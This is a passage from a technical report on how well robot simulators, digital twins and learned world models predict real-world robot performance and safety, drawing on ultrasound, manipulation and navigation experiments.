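Qian and colleagues designed an image generator to keep L small. For each probe position, their software maps the tissues, one network encodes this map, and another adds realistic ultrasound texture. The software uses the same random noise throughout a run so that the texture doesn't flicker. They trained policies entirely on simulated images and ran them on the physical robot without further training. The probe ended within 3 mm and 5 degrees of the target in 390 of 400 trials across four cross-sections. All ten failures were timeouts, and the probe never left its permitted area.

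To test the effect of L, the team made the simulator worse in two ways that left the images looking realistic.

In the first experiment, the simulator contained only real images. The team recorded ultrasound images at positions across a plane, and the simulator looked up the stored image for the probe's current position. Then they made it look up a displaced position instead. The displacement at each position stayed fixed, so the images didn't flicker, and it was zero at the target, so the target looked right. They trained a policy with each average displacement and tested it in 100 simulated and 100 real trials. The table shows seven of the ten conditions, with the team's estimate of L in the third column:

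| Average displacement | FID | Estimated L | Simulated successes | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 11.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 mm | 1.10 | 11.6 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 mm | 0.67 | 18.1 | 100 | 69 |
| 7.5 mm | 0.71 | 21.1 | 94 | 35 |
| 10 mm | 0.73 | 22.4 | 78 | 11 |
| 15 mm | 0.86 | 29.9 | 45 | 4 |
| 25 mm | 0.63 | 54.8 | 16 | 4 |

With a displacement of 5 mm, the policy succeeded in all 100 simulated trials but only 69 real ones, even though FID was slightly better than with no displacement. Across all ten conditions, the rank correlation between estimated L and real success was about −0.92. With the largest displacements, the policy failed in simulation too, so a developer would have noticed the problem. Moderate displacements are more dangerous because the simulated results still look good.

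The second experiment used the learned image generator and the full task, in which the policy also tilts and rotates the probe. This time the team distorted how neighbouring structures changed as the probe moved, while keeping the anatomy visible and the texture realistic:

| Average distortion | FID | Estimated L | Simulated successes | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.66 | 32 | 100 | 98 |
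| 2 mm | 31.29 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 mm | 31.23 | 123 | 100 | 97 |
| 4.5 mm | 30.78 | 133 | 99 | 100 |
| 5 mm | 31.15 | 184 | 100 | 73 |
| 5.5 mm | 30.70 | 263 | 100 | 2 |
| 7.5 mm | 30.35 | 303 | 100 | 0 |

Real success stayed between 97 and 100 up to a distortion of 4.5 mm, then collapsed within one more millimetre. Neither FID nor simulated success predicted this collapse. At 5 mm, some runs reached the target while others drifted to a separate cluster far from it. At 7.5 mm, the probe ended an average of 49 mm from the target.

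The bound would lead us to expect a plateau followed by a collapse, since a robot can tolerate a growing L as long as its contraction factor stays well below 1. The collapse is steep partly because the estimated L doubled between 4.5 and 5.5 mm of distortion. Because of the plateau, a perfect score on hardware doesn't show a developer how close the system is to collapse. For example, the simulator with 4.5 mm of distortion produced a policy that passed all 100 real trials.

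The team also trained policies with several published methods for turning simulated images into realistic ones, and these failed in a similar way. UVCGAN2 had the best FID, 21.81 compared with 29.66 for the team's own generator, but its policy succeeded in 92 of 100 simulated trials and none of the 100 real ones. Policies trained with three other methods succeeded in all 100 simulated trials but in only 1 to 7 real ones.

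The estimated L doesn't give a threshold for success that holds across experiments. In the experiment with real images, L was 21 and the robot succeeded 35 times, while in the full task, L was 133 and it succeeded 100 times. Such differences are expected because the bound also contains C and K, which differ between set-ups and which nobody measured. Even within the full task, the published method CUT had an L of only 43 but succeeded just 7 times on the robot. Its FID was 63, about twice that in the distortion experiment, so poor images may have been its main problem.

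These results also come from a single robot and a phantom. The team varied the contact force and moved the phantom during scans, but a phantom is much simpler than a patient. Qian and colleagues expect the analysis to apply to other sensors whose readings respond to the robot's actions, but have tested it only with ultrasound. They measured positioning rather than injury. A probe that ends 49 mm from its target has failed at its task, but the trials don't show whether it would have hurt anyone, particularly since a separate controller regulated the force.

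### Evidence that photorealism helps

The strongest evidence for photorealism comes from a much larger experiment. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs entirely in simulation and tested them in more than 10,000 trials on a physical two-armed robot. The five tasks were pressing a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. For each task and training condition, the VLA learned from 100 demonstrations. Its only view of the scene came from one colour camera.

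The team rendered the training images at three levels of realism. The low level used no ray tracing, the technique of following simulated light rays to produce realistic shadows and reflections. The medium level used ray tracing with 4 samples per pixel. The high level used 32 samples, followed each ray through more reflections and removed the remaining noise. In a fourth condition, the team severely distorted the physics. They lowered friction from 0.5 to 0.001 and gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s², and made objects bouncier. At that gravity, a cup dropped from 10 cm would take 2 seconds to land, compared with 0.14 seconds on Earth.

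Each of the four conditions had 1,560 real trials, with changes in tablecloth, lighting, objects, clutter and position. The table gives the real success rates in per cent, calculated from the published counts:

| Training condition | Bell | Cup | Hammer | Bowls | Bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low photorealism | 13 | 15 | 0 | 42 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium photorealism | 46 | 23 | 8 | 55 | 19 | 30 |
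| High photorealism | 50 | 41 | 12 | 63 | 24 | 38 |
| Distorted physics | 40 | 36 | 3 | 59 | 12 | 30 |

Going from low to high photorealism raised the average success rate by 23 percentage points, while replacing the distorted physics with normal physics raised it by only 8. Success improved with photorealism in every task, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Jin and colleagues conclude that visual fidelity matters more than physical fidelity for these VLAs.

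They also conclude that the benefit becomes marginal beyond the medium level. The average gain fell from 15 points for the first step to 8 for the second, but the second step still increased the number of successes by a quarter. The cup task gained twice as much from the second step as from the first.

The VLAs trained almost without gravity or friction still worked to some extent, probably because they learned by imitation. They copied arm movements from demonstrations, so the distorted physics could harm them only by changing those movements. A policy that learned by trial and error would have experienced the effects of the distorted physics directly. The harm varied by task. Distorted physics lowered success on the bowl task by only 4 points, but it halved success with the bottles and cut success with the hammer by three-quarters. Those two tasks require gripping and lifting, which depend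 on friction and weight.

### Less realistic simulators that transferred well

Some earlier methods worked without realistic simulation. In domain randomisation, developers randomly vary the simulated world during training, aiming to make the variations so broad that reality looks like another variation. Jin and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Tobin and colleagues, who proposed randomising textures, lighting and camera settings so that a network trained in simulation could guide a real robot's grasps. A table with a random pattern doesn't look like any real table, but a policy that has seen thousands of patterns learns to ignore them.

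Jin and colleagues measured how much each kind of variation contributes. With no randomisation, their VLAs succeeded in 7% of real trials on average. Varying one factor at a time raised this to 13% for lighting, 15% for backgrounds, 21% for camera position (shifted by up to 1 cm) and 27% for table height (varied by up to 3 cm). Combining all the variations gave 38%. Changes in table height and camera position alter the relation between where an object appears in the image and where the gripper has to go, so the policy has to learn that relation instead of memorising one view.

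The team also tried changing the background texture at every simulation step instead of once per run. The resulting video was very unrealistic, with the tablecloth's pattern changing many times a second, but the average success rate rose from 15% to 21%.

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) found that simulating physics in less detail can improve transfer in navigation. The experiment didn't vary image quality, and the policy received only depth images, which record distances and contain no colour or texture. The result is therefore not evidence against realistic images, although people sometimes take it that way.

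The team trained policies to steer a four-legged robot through buildings, using two versions of a simulator. The detailed version computed the forces in the leg joints 240 times a second. The simple version moved the robot's body directly to the commanded position without simulating the legs. The team then tested each type of policy in 15 runs through an office lobby on a real Spot robot, whose manufacturer supplies the software that controls its legs.

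Policies from the simple simulator reached the goal in all 15 runs. Policies from two versions of the detailed simulator reached it in about 40% and 67% of runs. Spot's own collision avoidance stepped in at 10 cm from an obstacle, and the team also counted how often the robot came within 20 cm. Policies from the two detailed versions averaged 41.2 and 12.9 such approaches per run, compared with 3.1 for a policy trained in the simple simulator. Part of this difference arose because the less successful policies got stuck and took more steps, but they also came close to obstacles more often per step.

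Truong and colleagues give two reasons for the result. The simple simulator ran faster, so its policies had about ten times as much practice. The other policies had also adapted to details of the simulated legs that were wrong for the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues warn more generally that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors and then be dangerous on hardware. Adding back some realism based on measurements did help. Truong and colleagues recorded how far Spot's actual speed differed from the commanded speed in 6,000 samples and added similar errors to the simple simulator. Policies trained this way took more direct routes and made slightly fewer close approaches, 2.5 to 2.8 per run.

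The experiment shows that a simulator can leave out the mechanics of walking if reliable software on the robot handles them. Truong and colleagues say this wouldn't work for tasks such as dexterous manipulation, where the policy has to deal with contact directly.

### When appearance is the limiting factor

The VLA and ultrasound results are compatible because the two teams changed different things. Jin and colleagues rendered the same simulated scenes at every level of photorealism, so a cup moved correctly across the picture even without a realistic shadow. Better rendering could help the VLA recognise the cup without disrupting its response to movement. Qian and colleagues kept the appearance almost constant but disrupted the response to movement.

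Appearance also mattered for ultrasound when the images were crude enough. When Qian and colleagues replaced part of their generator with a faster network that produced much cruder images, FID rose from 30 to 211. The policy trained on those images succeeded in only 18 real trials, even though the estimated L was 92, lower than in two of the distorted simulators whose policies succeeded in at least 97.

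A method that improves appearance therefore needs to preserve the geometry. *RoboRender* (2026) presents a video generator that makes plain simulated images photorealistic while preserving the shapes and positions in the scene. The paper attributes its policies' success on real robots, including opening a drawer and a fridge, to the added realism. This fits both sets of results, since the method starts from a simulator that already moves objects correctly.

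Whether images or physics matter more also depends on the task. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) trained policies to push a T-shaped block using a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations. It repeated the training with a second simulator in place of the real robot, so that the gap could be controlled precisely. Policies did 15.5% better when the physics of the two simulators matched exactly than when it differed slightly. They were least sensitive to shifts in object colours.

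Perfectly matched images even lowered success slightly when the physics differed. The policies had learned to push differently in each simulator, and the matched images no longer showed which simulator was in use. Success recovered when the team gave the policy the source of each image. When the physics matched too, identical images helped. The drop in success affects only policies trained on a mix of simulators, but it shows that better images can hurt performance while the physics is still wrong.

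Pushing doesn't always depend more on physics, though. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, used a simulator built from scans of real scenes to predict the success of policies trained on real data. They removed either the colour correction or the fitted physics and measured the correlation between simulated and real success rates:

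| Task | Full simulator | Without colour correction | Without fitted physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a plush toy | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Threading a rope through a clip | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

Wrong physics did more damage than wrong colours for the plush toy, because its limbs no longer fitted into the box properly. Wrong colours did far more damage for the block, because the robot perceived it differently and so pushed it differently.

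None of these experiments can show in general whether images or physics matter more, because the two kinds of error have no common unit. Wei and colleagues note this problem in their own comparison. It also applies to the VLA study, where the low level of photorealism was an ordinary renderer but the distorted physics was deliberately extreme. Choosing different levels could have changed the size of either effect.

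### What realistic images can say about safety

Most of these experiments measured task success. Jin and colleagues counted completed tasks, while Qian and colleagues recorded where the probe ended up and how long it took. Only Truong and colleagues counted something close to a safety violation, and they didn't vary image quality. It is therefore unknown how much photorealism improves the agreement between simulated and real violation rates.

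A realistic image probably helps most with safety properties that depend on recognition, such as leaving the bleach alone, because crude lighting and textures may cause the simulated arm to overlook a bottle it would recognise in reality, or the reverse.

Realistic images show much less about the arm's other requirements. A gripper holding a paper cup looks nearly the same at 5 N as at 8 N until the cup starts to buckle. A picture of a moving arm doesn't show how long it will take to stop, and even a convincing video of the arm stopping in front of a person doesn't show whether the braking delay is right.

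Engineers can test action fidelity directly, without running the policy or putting anyone at risk. Qian and colleagues estimated L by grouping pairs of images according to how far the probe had moved between them, then comparing the changes in simulated and real features within each group. For the mobile arm, engineers could move the wrist camera by 1, 2, 5 and 10 cm in front of a cup, repeat the movements in the simulator, and compare how far the cup shifts in the real and simulated images. If the difference is the same at every distance, it is a constant error, and an extra margin may cover it. If it grows with distance, it acts like L and can stop the arm from settling on its target. Recording when each image arrives during the same session would reveal a missing delay, but checking contact force would require a force sensor.

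## What does a digital twin add to a simulator?

Engineers can measure how a real wrist camera responds to movement and correct their simulator to match. If they do the same for the whole robot and its surroundings, and keep doing it as both change, the simulator becomes a digital twin.

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin as a virtual representation that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system. The representation must also be "dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", be able to predict, and inform decisions. Information therefore flows both ways, with measurements updating the model and the model's predictions affecting what people or machines do with the physical system. Updates can happen in real time or between uses, as when engineers revise the model of an aircraft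 engine after a flight.

Robotics researchers often use the term "digital twin" more loosely. Zhang and colleagues call their simulated plush toy and rope digital twins, although they fitted each one to a single video and didn't update it afterwards. A one-time scan of a kitchen can be an excellent copy on the day someone makes it, but it is no longer accurate once people have moved the furniture and the robot arm's brakes have worn.

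The simulator built by Abou-Chakra and colleagues is closer to the definition, because camera images keep correcting it and the real arm copies the simulated arm's joint positions. But the corrections apply only to positions and orientations. Mass, friction and the other physical parameters keep their initial values.

### Building a twin

The first step is to record the scene. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a system for testing policies in copies of real scenes, uses a video of two to five minutes. A printed board with a known pattern sets the scale, because a kitchen and a perfect half-size model of it would look the same on video. *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes the scale from the robot in the video, whose dimensions are known. Scale matters for clearance because a 2% error puts an object that is 3 m away 6 cm out of place.

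The next step is to reconstruct the scene's appearance, usually by Gaussian splatting. This method represents a scene as many small, soft-edged patches of colour, each with its own position, orientation, size and opacity. To draw an image, the software projects the patches onto the image plane and blends them. It compares the result with the video frames and adjusts the patches until the two match. It can then draw the scene from new viewpoints, such as that of a camera on the robot's wrist.

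The patches have no solid surface, so a simulated gripper would pass straight through them. Jain and colleagues therefore estimate where the surfaces are and convert them into a mesh of triangles. The physics engine uses the mesh to compute contact, and the patches supply the images. For loose objects, a generative model turns one or more photographs into a complete 3D shape, including sides that no photograph shows. Those sides are guesses, so a clearance test that depends on them can be wrong if their shape is wrong.

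Building a scene this way takes less than an hour, including about 20 minutes of human work. The scene looks right and has roughly the right shape, but the scan doesn't measure how heavy the objects are or how easily they slide. Jain and colleagues use Isaac Sim's default contact settings and the manufacturer's values for the arm, and leave users to estimate the masses.

Engineers have to find the remaining values by system identification, adjusting a model's parameters until it reproduces recorded behaviour. Delay and braking are comparatively easy to measure, because a robot can log its own commands and joint positions. An engineer commands a sudden stop, notes when the joints begin to slow and how quickly, and repeats the test at several speeds and loads. The camera's delay needs a separate test, such as filming a lamp that switches on at a known time.

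For objects, *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The software simulates a recorded motion in MuJoCo with many contact settings, measures how far each simulated path departs from the real one, and searches further among the settings that matched best. *RigPI* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses measured forces and starts the search from values suggested by a vision-language model.

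Finally, the engineers compare the twin with physical trials that they didn't use to build it, preferably at new speeds and with new loads. Each of the mobile arm's safety requirements depends on different steps:

| Step | What it supplies | Requirement that needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and Gaussian splatting | Appearance | Leave hazardous objects alone |
| Mesh and scale | Shapes, positions | Stay 0.5 m from people |
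| Logged robot motions | Delay, braking | Stop in time |
| Measured pushes, pulls and lifts | Mass, friction, stiffness | Limit contact force, avoid spills |
| Held-out trials | Size of the remaining error | All five |

None of these steps provides the model of the liquid that predicting spills requires.

### Paired trials in reconstructed scenes

Three groups have compared reconstructed scenes with the real ones in paired trials. All three measured task performance, and none counted safety violations.

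Jain and colleagues rebuilt six real scenes in simulation and tested several VLA policies, including π0 and π0.5, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy in each scene. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. Each scene's correlation is uncertain because it comes from only a handful of policies.

Before testing the policies in simulation, the team gave each one a short round of extra training that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this training, the simulated scores didn't rank the policies reliably, probably because of small visual flaws such as missing shadows. If a developer deploys a policy without the extra training, the policy tested in simulation is slightly different from the one in the kitchen.

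The team also tested images and motion separately. When a policy received simulated images but the arm moved as in reality, performance fell by about 25%. When it received real images and the arm moved as in the simulator, performance didn't fall. The second result supports the simulator's model of the arm's motion, but not its default values for friction and contact, because a real arm copied the simulated arm's positions and touched real objects.

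Each run earned a score for progress. In one task, the robot had to put a cup of latte on a cutting board. It earned points for reaching the cup, picking it up and putting it on the board, but lost no points for tilting the cup or hitting something on the way.

Zhang and colleagues, whose simulated and real success rates had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, also replayed the real robot's commands in their simulator. The images then have no influence, so a replay tests the physics run by run:

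| Task | Real successes | Successes in replay | Runs with different outcomes | Real failures that succeeded in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a plush toy | 131 of 300 | 143 of 300 | 62 (21%) | 37 of 169 (22%) |
| Threading a rope | 300 of 405 | 304 of 405 | 52 (13%) | 28 of 105 (27%) |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 80 of 192 | 64 of 192 | 18 (9%) | 1 of 112 (1%) |

For the rope, the success rates were almost identical, at 74% and 75%, but more than a quarter of the real failures became successes when replayed in the twin. If a twin of the mobile arm missed spills at that rate, its operator would overlook more than one spill in four. Replay is a harsh test, however, because a running policy could detect the rope drifting off course and correct for it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that simplified contact or friction caused the errors with the toy.

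Their simulator also couldn't show whether the gripper squeezes too hard, because the engineers set the grip force in advance. The simulated gripper stops closing when the total contact force reaches that preset value.

Abou-Chakra and colleagues' simulator correctly ranked four training stages, each of which they tested in 60 real trials. The ranking doesn't show that continuous updating helps, because the team switched off the camera corrections for the simulated runs, which had no real scene to supply them. They also counted a simulated run as a success when the policy's own estimate of its progress exceeded 0.9, so a policy that overestimated its progress would have scored too high.

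Absolute rates can differ between simulation and reality even when the simulated scene has passed checks against the real one. In *Agentic RSR*, Li and colleagues compared their reconstructions with the original views and checked that the robot could interact with the objects as the task required. The overall success rate on the real robots was 80% of the simulated rate.

### Same motion, different forces

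A twin can reproduce every recorded motion and still predict the wrong forces, because several sets of parameters may fit the same recording. Suppose the mobile arm pushes a drawer and lets go. The drawer slows at a rate equal to its friction divided by its mass, so a video of it reveals this ratio but neither number. A light drawer with little friction and a heavy one with more can move identically:

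| | Light drawer | Heavy drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 2 kg | 6 kg |
| Friction | 4 N | 12 N |
| Deceleration after release | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Pull needed to accelerate it at 1 m/s² | 6 N | 18 N |
| Peak force on a trapped finger at 0.5 m/s | 194 N | 335 N |

The last row uses the two-mass collision model and the hand stiffness of 75 N/mm from ISO/TS 15066, and assumes the finger can't recoil. The 280 N limit for brief contact lies between the two forces, so the drawer would count as safe in one twin but not in the other, and nothing in the video favors either twin.

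A single force measurement resolves the ambiguity. If accelerating the drawer at 1 m/s² takes 18 N, only the heavy drawer fits. *ForceTwin* (Engelbracht, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that motion alone determines inertia and friction only up to a common scale, and that measured force supplies the scale. An unknown force during the recording, such as the pull of somebody's hand, makes the ambiguity even greater. *PhysVLMM* (Ghosh, 2026) proves that any combination of inertia, damping and friction then fits any smooth motion without contact, because the hand could have supplied whatever force that combination requires.

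The same problem affects the robot's joints. Many modern robots don't measure joint torque directly, so engineers can observe only the combined effect of friction and inertia, according to *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* (2026). Measuring the power supplied to a joint and the energy it loses helps to separate the two.

Engelbracht and colleagues measure objects with a handheld gripper that contains a force sensor. A person opens and closes a door with it at different speeds, and the software fits the equation

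τ = I·q̈ + μ·sgn(q̇) + b·q̇ + mechanism

Here τ is the measured effort, q is the door's position, and q̇ and q̈ are its speed and acceleration. Slow movements reveal the friction μ, a range of speeds reveals the damping b, and sharp accelerations reveal the inertia I. A small neural network learns the last term, which accounts for springs and door closers.

Fitting the values nearly halved the error in inertia compared with a vision-language model's guess. A Spot robot and a Franka arm then used the fitted values in nine combinations of robot and object. They achieved 87% of their goals, compared with 60% with the guessed values and 57% with only the object's shape and joint. Without the fitted values, the robots stalled at doors with strong closers.

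Force measurements can also be ambiguous. Suppose it takes a steady 10 N to pull a drawer open. The whole 10 N may be friction, or 4 N may be friction and 6 N a spring that pulls the drawer shut. Both drawers take the same force to open, but only the one with the spring closes by itself when the arm lets go, which could trap someone's fingers. Ghosh shows that a pull in one direction determines only the sum of the two forces, so the arm would also have to push the drawer shut to separate them.

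Ghosh's method keeps the whole range of values that fit the data. When asked whether a planned pull would keep a door or drawer moving, it can answer "insufficient evidence". On recordings of people opening real doors and drawers in 17 homes, the share of "yes" answers that were wrong stayed within the stated risk at every level from 2 to 30%. The question didn't cover the larger force that may be needed to start the door or drawer moving.

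We also can't infer anything about one drawer from a measurement of another unless the two are related. When Ghosh assumed that nearby parts that look similar need similar force, the typical error for parts nobody had pulled fell from 56% to 42%. An error of 42% may be low enough to plan a careful first pull, but it is too high to support a claim that a force limit holds.

Parameters can also be wrong because the physics model is wrong. *TwinTrack* (2025), which tracks objects during contact, notes that simulators oversimplify contact, so a fit may settle on false values that compensate for the missing physics. These values match the recorded motion well but may predict a new kind of collision poorly.

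When an object touches several things at once, even perfect values for mass and friction may not determine the individual forces. If a pot stands on four rigid feet, the four forces must add up to its weight, but the equations allow many ways of dividing the weight between them. Different simulators may therefore give different answers, according to *Learning to Predict Contact Force Distributions from Vision Leveraging Object Geometry Priors* (2026). The predicted force on a fingertip under one of the feet could then depend on which simulator is used.

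### How a twin goes out of date

A digital twin that passed every test may be wrong months later. The National Academies point out that a model's assumptions can become invalid as the physical system changes, and conclude that validation has to continue for as long as the twin is in use.

The scene can change within seconds, as when somebody leaves a chair in the arm's path. A camera can detect this and correct the chair's position in the twin. But some changes are invisible, such as when somebody fills a drawer with plates and it becomes perhaps several times as heavy.

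Wear is slow and equally hard to see. Suppose the mobile arm's brakes wear until it slows at 1.6 m/s² instead of 2. At 1 m/s, the braking distance grows from 25 to 31 cm, which uses up a safety margin of 5 cm. A weekly stopping test would detect the change, but images of the kitchen would not. New software for the arm, a heavier gripper or a replacement camera can change the delay or the braking suddenly, so the same test is needed after each one.

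Conclusions that people drew from the twin before correcting it are still based on the old values. If the operator ran 10,000 simulated trials with the old braking value, the resulting violation rate describes the arm as it used to be. The operator has to rerun the trials with the new value and collect new pairs for any correction based on paired physical trials.

### What continuous updating can detect

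A twin that runs alongside the robot can detect changes by comparing its predictions with measurements. If the twin predicts that the arm will stop in 0.6 s but the joints take 0.7 s, something is wrong with the brakes, the load or the model. The operator can slow the arm down before finding the cause.

The twin is more useful if its parameters come from measurements. As Engelbracht and colleagues note, strong resistance may mean that a drawer is stuck and the robot should stop, or that a door has a spring and the robot should push harder. If the twin records a measured force of 15 N to open the door against its spring, the robot can treat 15 N as normal and 40 N as a fault. If the twin uses default values, the robot can't distinguish the two cases.

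Continuous correction can also hide an error. Suppose the friction in the twin is wrong, so that a sliding block's acceleration is off by 0.5 m/s². If cameras restore the block's correct position and speed 60 times a second, the error between two corrections is less than 0.1 mm, and the twin looks accurate. But a prediction of where the block will be in one second gets no corrections, so it is off by 25 cm. In a log of the corrections, the operator could see that they always push the block the same way. Abou-Chakra and colleagues suggest estimating friction and mass during operation as a future improvement.

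Their twin also loses track of an object when the cameras can't see it for long, which is common when a gripper closes around a cup. It can also fail during contact, because the physics engine doesn't allow solid objects to overlap. If the simulated pusher is in the way, the corrections can't move the simulated block to the real block's position. This happened more often with a policy trained only on simulated demonstrations, in which the pusher had passed too close to the block and hit it in the simulation but not in reality. Synchronisation is therefore least dependable during contact, when the forces matter.

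A digital twin can only update from what its sensors have already recorded. The cameras can show that a person has entered the kitchen, but not whether they will step in front of the arm a second later. The cameras may show within a frame or two that a cup has begun to slip, perhaps early enough for the arm to tighten its grip. But a wet cup can look like a dry one, so the twin can't predict the slip until the fingers have touched the cup and measured its friction.

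## Can a learned world model reveal unsafe robot behaviour?

A learned world model can reveal unsafe behaviour that recurs on the physical robot, even in scenes that nobody has built or scanned. A generated video in which nothing goes wrong is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may get the physics wrong, for example by showing a cup rising after the gripper has missed it.

A digital twin needs a scan of the site and measurements of the robot, but a learned world model can start from one set of camera images. An engineer can edit those images to add a knife, a full glass or somebody's hand.

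### How a policy runs inside a generated video

The policy and the world model take turns:

1. The policy receives the starting images and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of actions, such as one second of motion.
2. The world model generates the frames that the robot's cameras would record during that motion.
3. The policy receives the newest generated frames and chooses its next actions.
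4. After a fixed time, the run ends and somebody scores the video. The scorer is either a person or a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that answers written questions about images.

Most of these world models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the earlier frames and the robot's actions. Because the noise differs between runs, two videos generated from the same starting image can end differently. One video that shows no unsafe behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the robot is safe, even in that scene.

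Many policies also need the positions of the robot's own joints, which a video doesn't supply. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculate them by adding up the velocities that the policy commands. This assumes that the generated arm moves exactly as commanded and stops as soon as the policy commands a stop, so a test of the mobile arm in such a loop couldn't reveal weak brakes. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train their model to predict the measured joint positions together with the video. The model could in principle learn the lag between command and motion, but they tested it on task success, not on stopping.

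### How errors build up

During training, a world model usually predicts the next frames from real ones. In a test, only the first images are real, and the model predicts every later frame from its own output. If a cup's handle blurs in one frame, the model predicts the next frame from that blurred image, and the policy may reach for the wrong place.

Even rare errors become likely over a long task. Suppose the model has a 1% chance per exchange of a mistake that changes the outcome, such as losing the cup. ProWorld's shorter tasks take about 25 exchanges between policy and model, and most of its longer ones take more than 80. The chance of at least one such mistake is 22% after 25 exchanges and 55% after 80. A physics simulator has its own errors, but a cup can't vanish from it, because the program keeps a list of objects.

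*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) compared generated videos with real recordings over 40 seconds. With the video generator SVD, the typical pixel error grew from about 20% of the full brightness range in the first eight seconds to about 45% in the last eight. With another generator, Wan 2.1, and a memory that always keeps the first frame available, the error grew only from 10% to 13%. The memory helps the model keep a cup's appearance consistent, but it doesn't provide information about whether the gripper is holding the cup.

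Developers can reduce the drift by training a model on its own generated frames, but Jeon and colleagues found in a small test that this produced plausible videos that followed the robot's actions less closely. A recording shows what an action did to the real scene, but the generated scene may already be different. Jeon and colleagues' own method mixes slightly wrong generated frames with real ones.

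The actions given to a model can also have little effect on its output. Ma and colleagues supplied the actions to the same generator in several ways and scored how well the arm in the video followed its real path, with 1 as a perfect score. Without actions, the generator scored 0.158. With actions supplied through cross-attention, the mechanism many generators use to take in text, it scored 0.162. Drawing the planned motion as an image and adding it to the generator's input raised the score to 0.353. As with the ultrasound simulators, images that look realistic can still change incorrectly with movement.

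These design choices affect how well a world model predicts real results. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) changed only how their model compresses images before predicting and how it turns the predictions back into images. With the same training budget, this raised the correlation with real-world policy results by up to 0.45. A good correlation for one world model is therefore poor evidence that another will predict real results well, even if both started from similar software and data.

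### Predicting success on real robots

Google DeepMind's study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, is the broadest test of a learned world model that also covers safety. The team ran eight versions of a policy on five tasks with a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in Spanish. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The comparison with the real robot drew on more than 1,600 physical trials, including those with altered scenes.

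The world model ranked the eight policies correctly but predicted lower success rates than they achieved in reality. This error is cautious for task success but may not be for safety, because an arm that grasps fewer cups also has fewer chances to spill them. The world model could therefore make the arm look both less capable and safer than it is.

The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small plush toy, a large plush toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle to each scene. The editor changed only the overhead image, so a second version of Veo generated matching views for the other three cameras. The team rebuilt the altered scenes on real tables as closely as it could.

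For the best policy, the world model predicted that the toys would affect success least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials confirmed this order, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. This correlation is based on only four kinds of change, so its 95% interval includes zero. As further evidence, the model also predicted how five policies would compare within each kind of altered scene, though less well for unfamiliar objects, where all five usually failed.

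The videos also showed that the policy often went for a more familiar banana when the instruction named a pink brush, which it had never seen in training. An operator who saw this failure would have reason to check what the mobile arm does when a bottle of bleach is next to a bottle of lemonade.

### Adding hazards to the picture

For the safety tests, the team generated pairs of an image and an instruction that involved a hazard, such as a sharp knife, a hot object or a full glass. They kept only scenes in which the danger depended on both the image and the instruction. For example, "Pick up the bottle" is ambiguous if one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without running the policy.

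In one generated run, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block. The gripper moved to the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could break the screen. The team set up both scenes with real props, and the physical robot did the same thing in each.

These results show that two hazards from the generated videos also occurred on the physical robot, both of which depend mostly on recognition. But they are examples, and the study gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a missed-hazard rate. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require the number of unsafe videos the team tried to reproduce, including those whose hazards didn't recur. Calculating a missed-hazard rate would require physical trials of scenes in which the robot in the generated video behaved safely.

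An operator could estimate both rates with a fairly small experiment. Suppose the operator generates 200 scenes with hazards, and the mobile arm behaves unsafely in 40 of the videos. The operator randomly picks 20 of these 40 scenes and 20 of the other 160, then stages the 20 selected from each group with props.

| Generated video | Scenes | Staged with props | Unsafe on the robot | Estimated unsafe scenes |
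|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40 | 20 | 14 | 28 |
| Safe | 160 | 20 | 2 | 16 |

In this example, 30% of the alarms are false, and the world model misses 16 of about 44 real hazards, or 36%. The 36% is rough because it is based on finding 2 unsafe scenes out of 20, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from 1 to 32%. A test of only the 40 scenes that raised an alarm would not have found any of these missed hazards.

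Props also limit what such an experiment can show, because a rubber hand stays still, while a person might pull away or reach for the block at the same time as the robot.

### Imagined success

For safety, the most serious error a world model can make is to show a failed action succeeding. Wang and colleagues call this an interaction hallucination. For example, the gripper closes beside a banana, but the banana rises with it in the generated video. On the real robot, the banana would stay on the table. If the object were a full cup, a gripper that missed might knock it over, but the video would show a clean lift instead of a spill.

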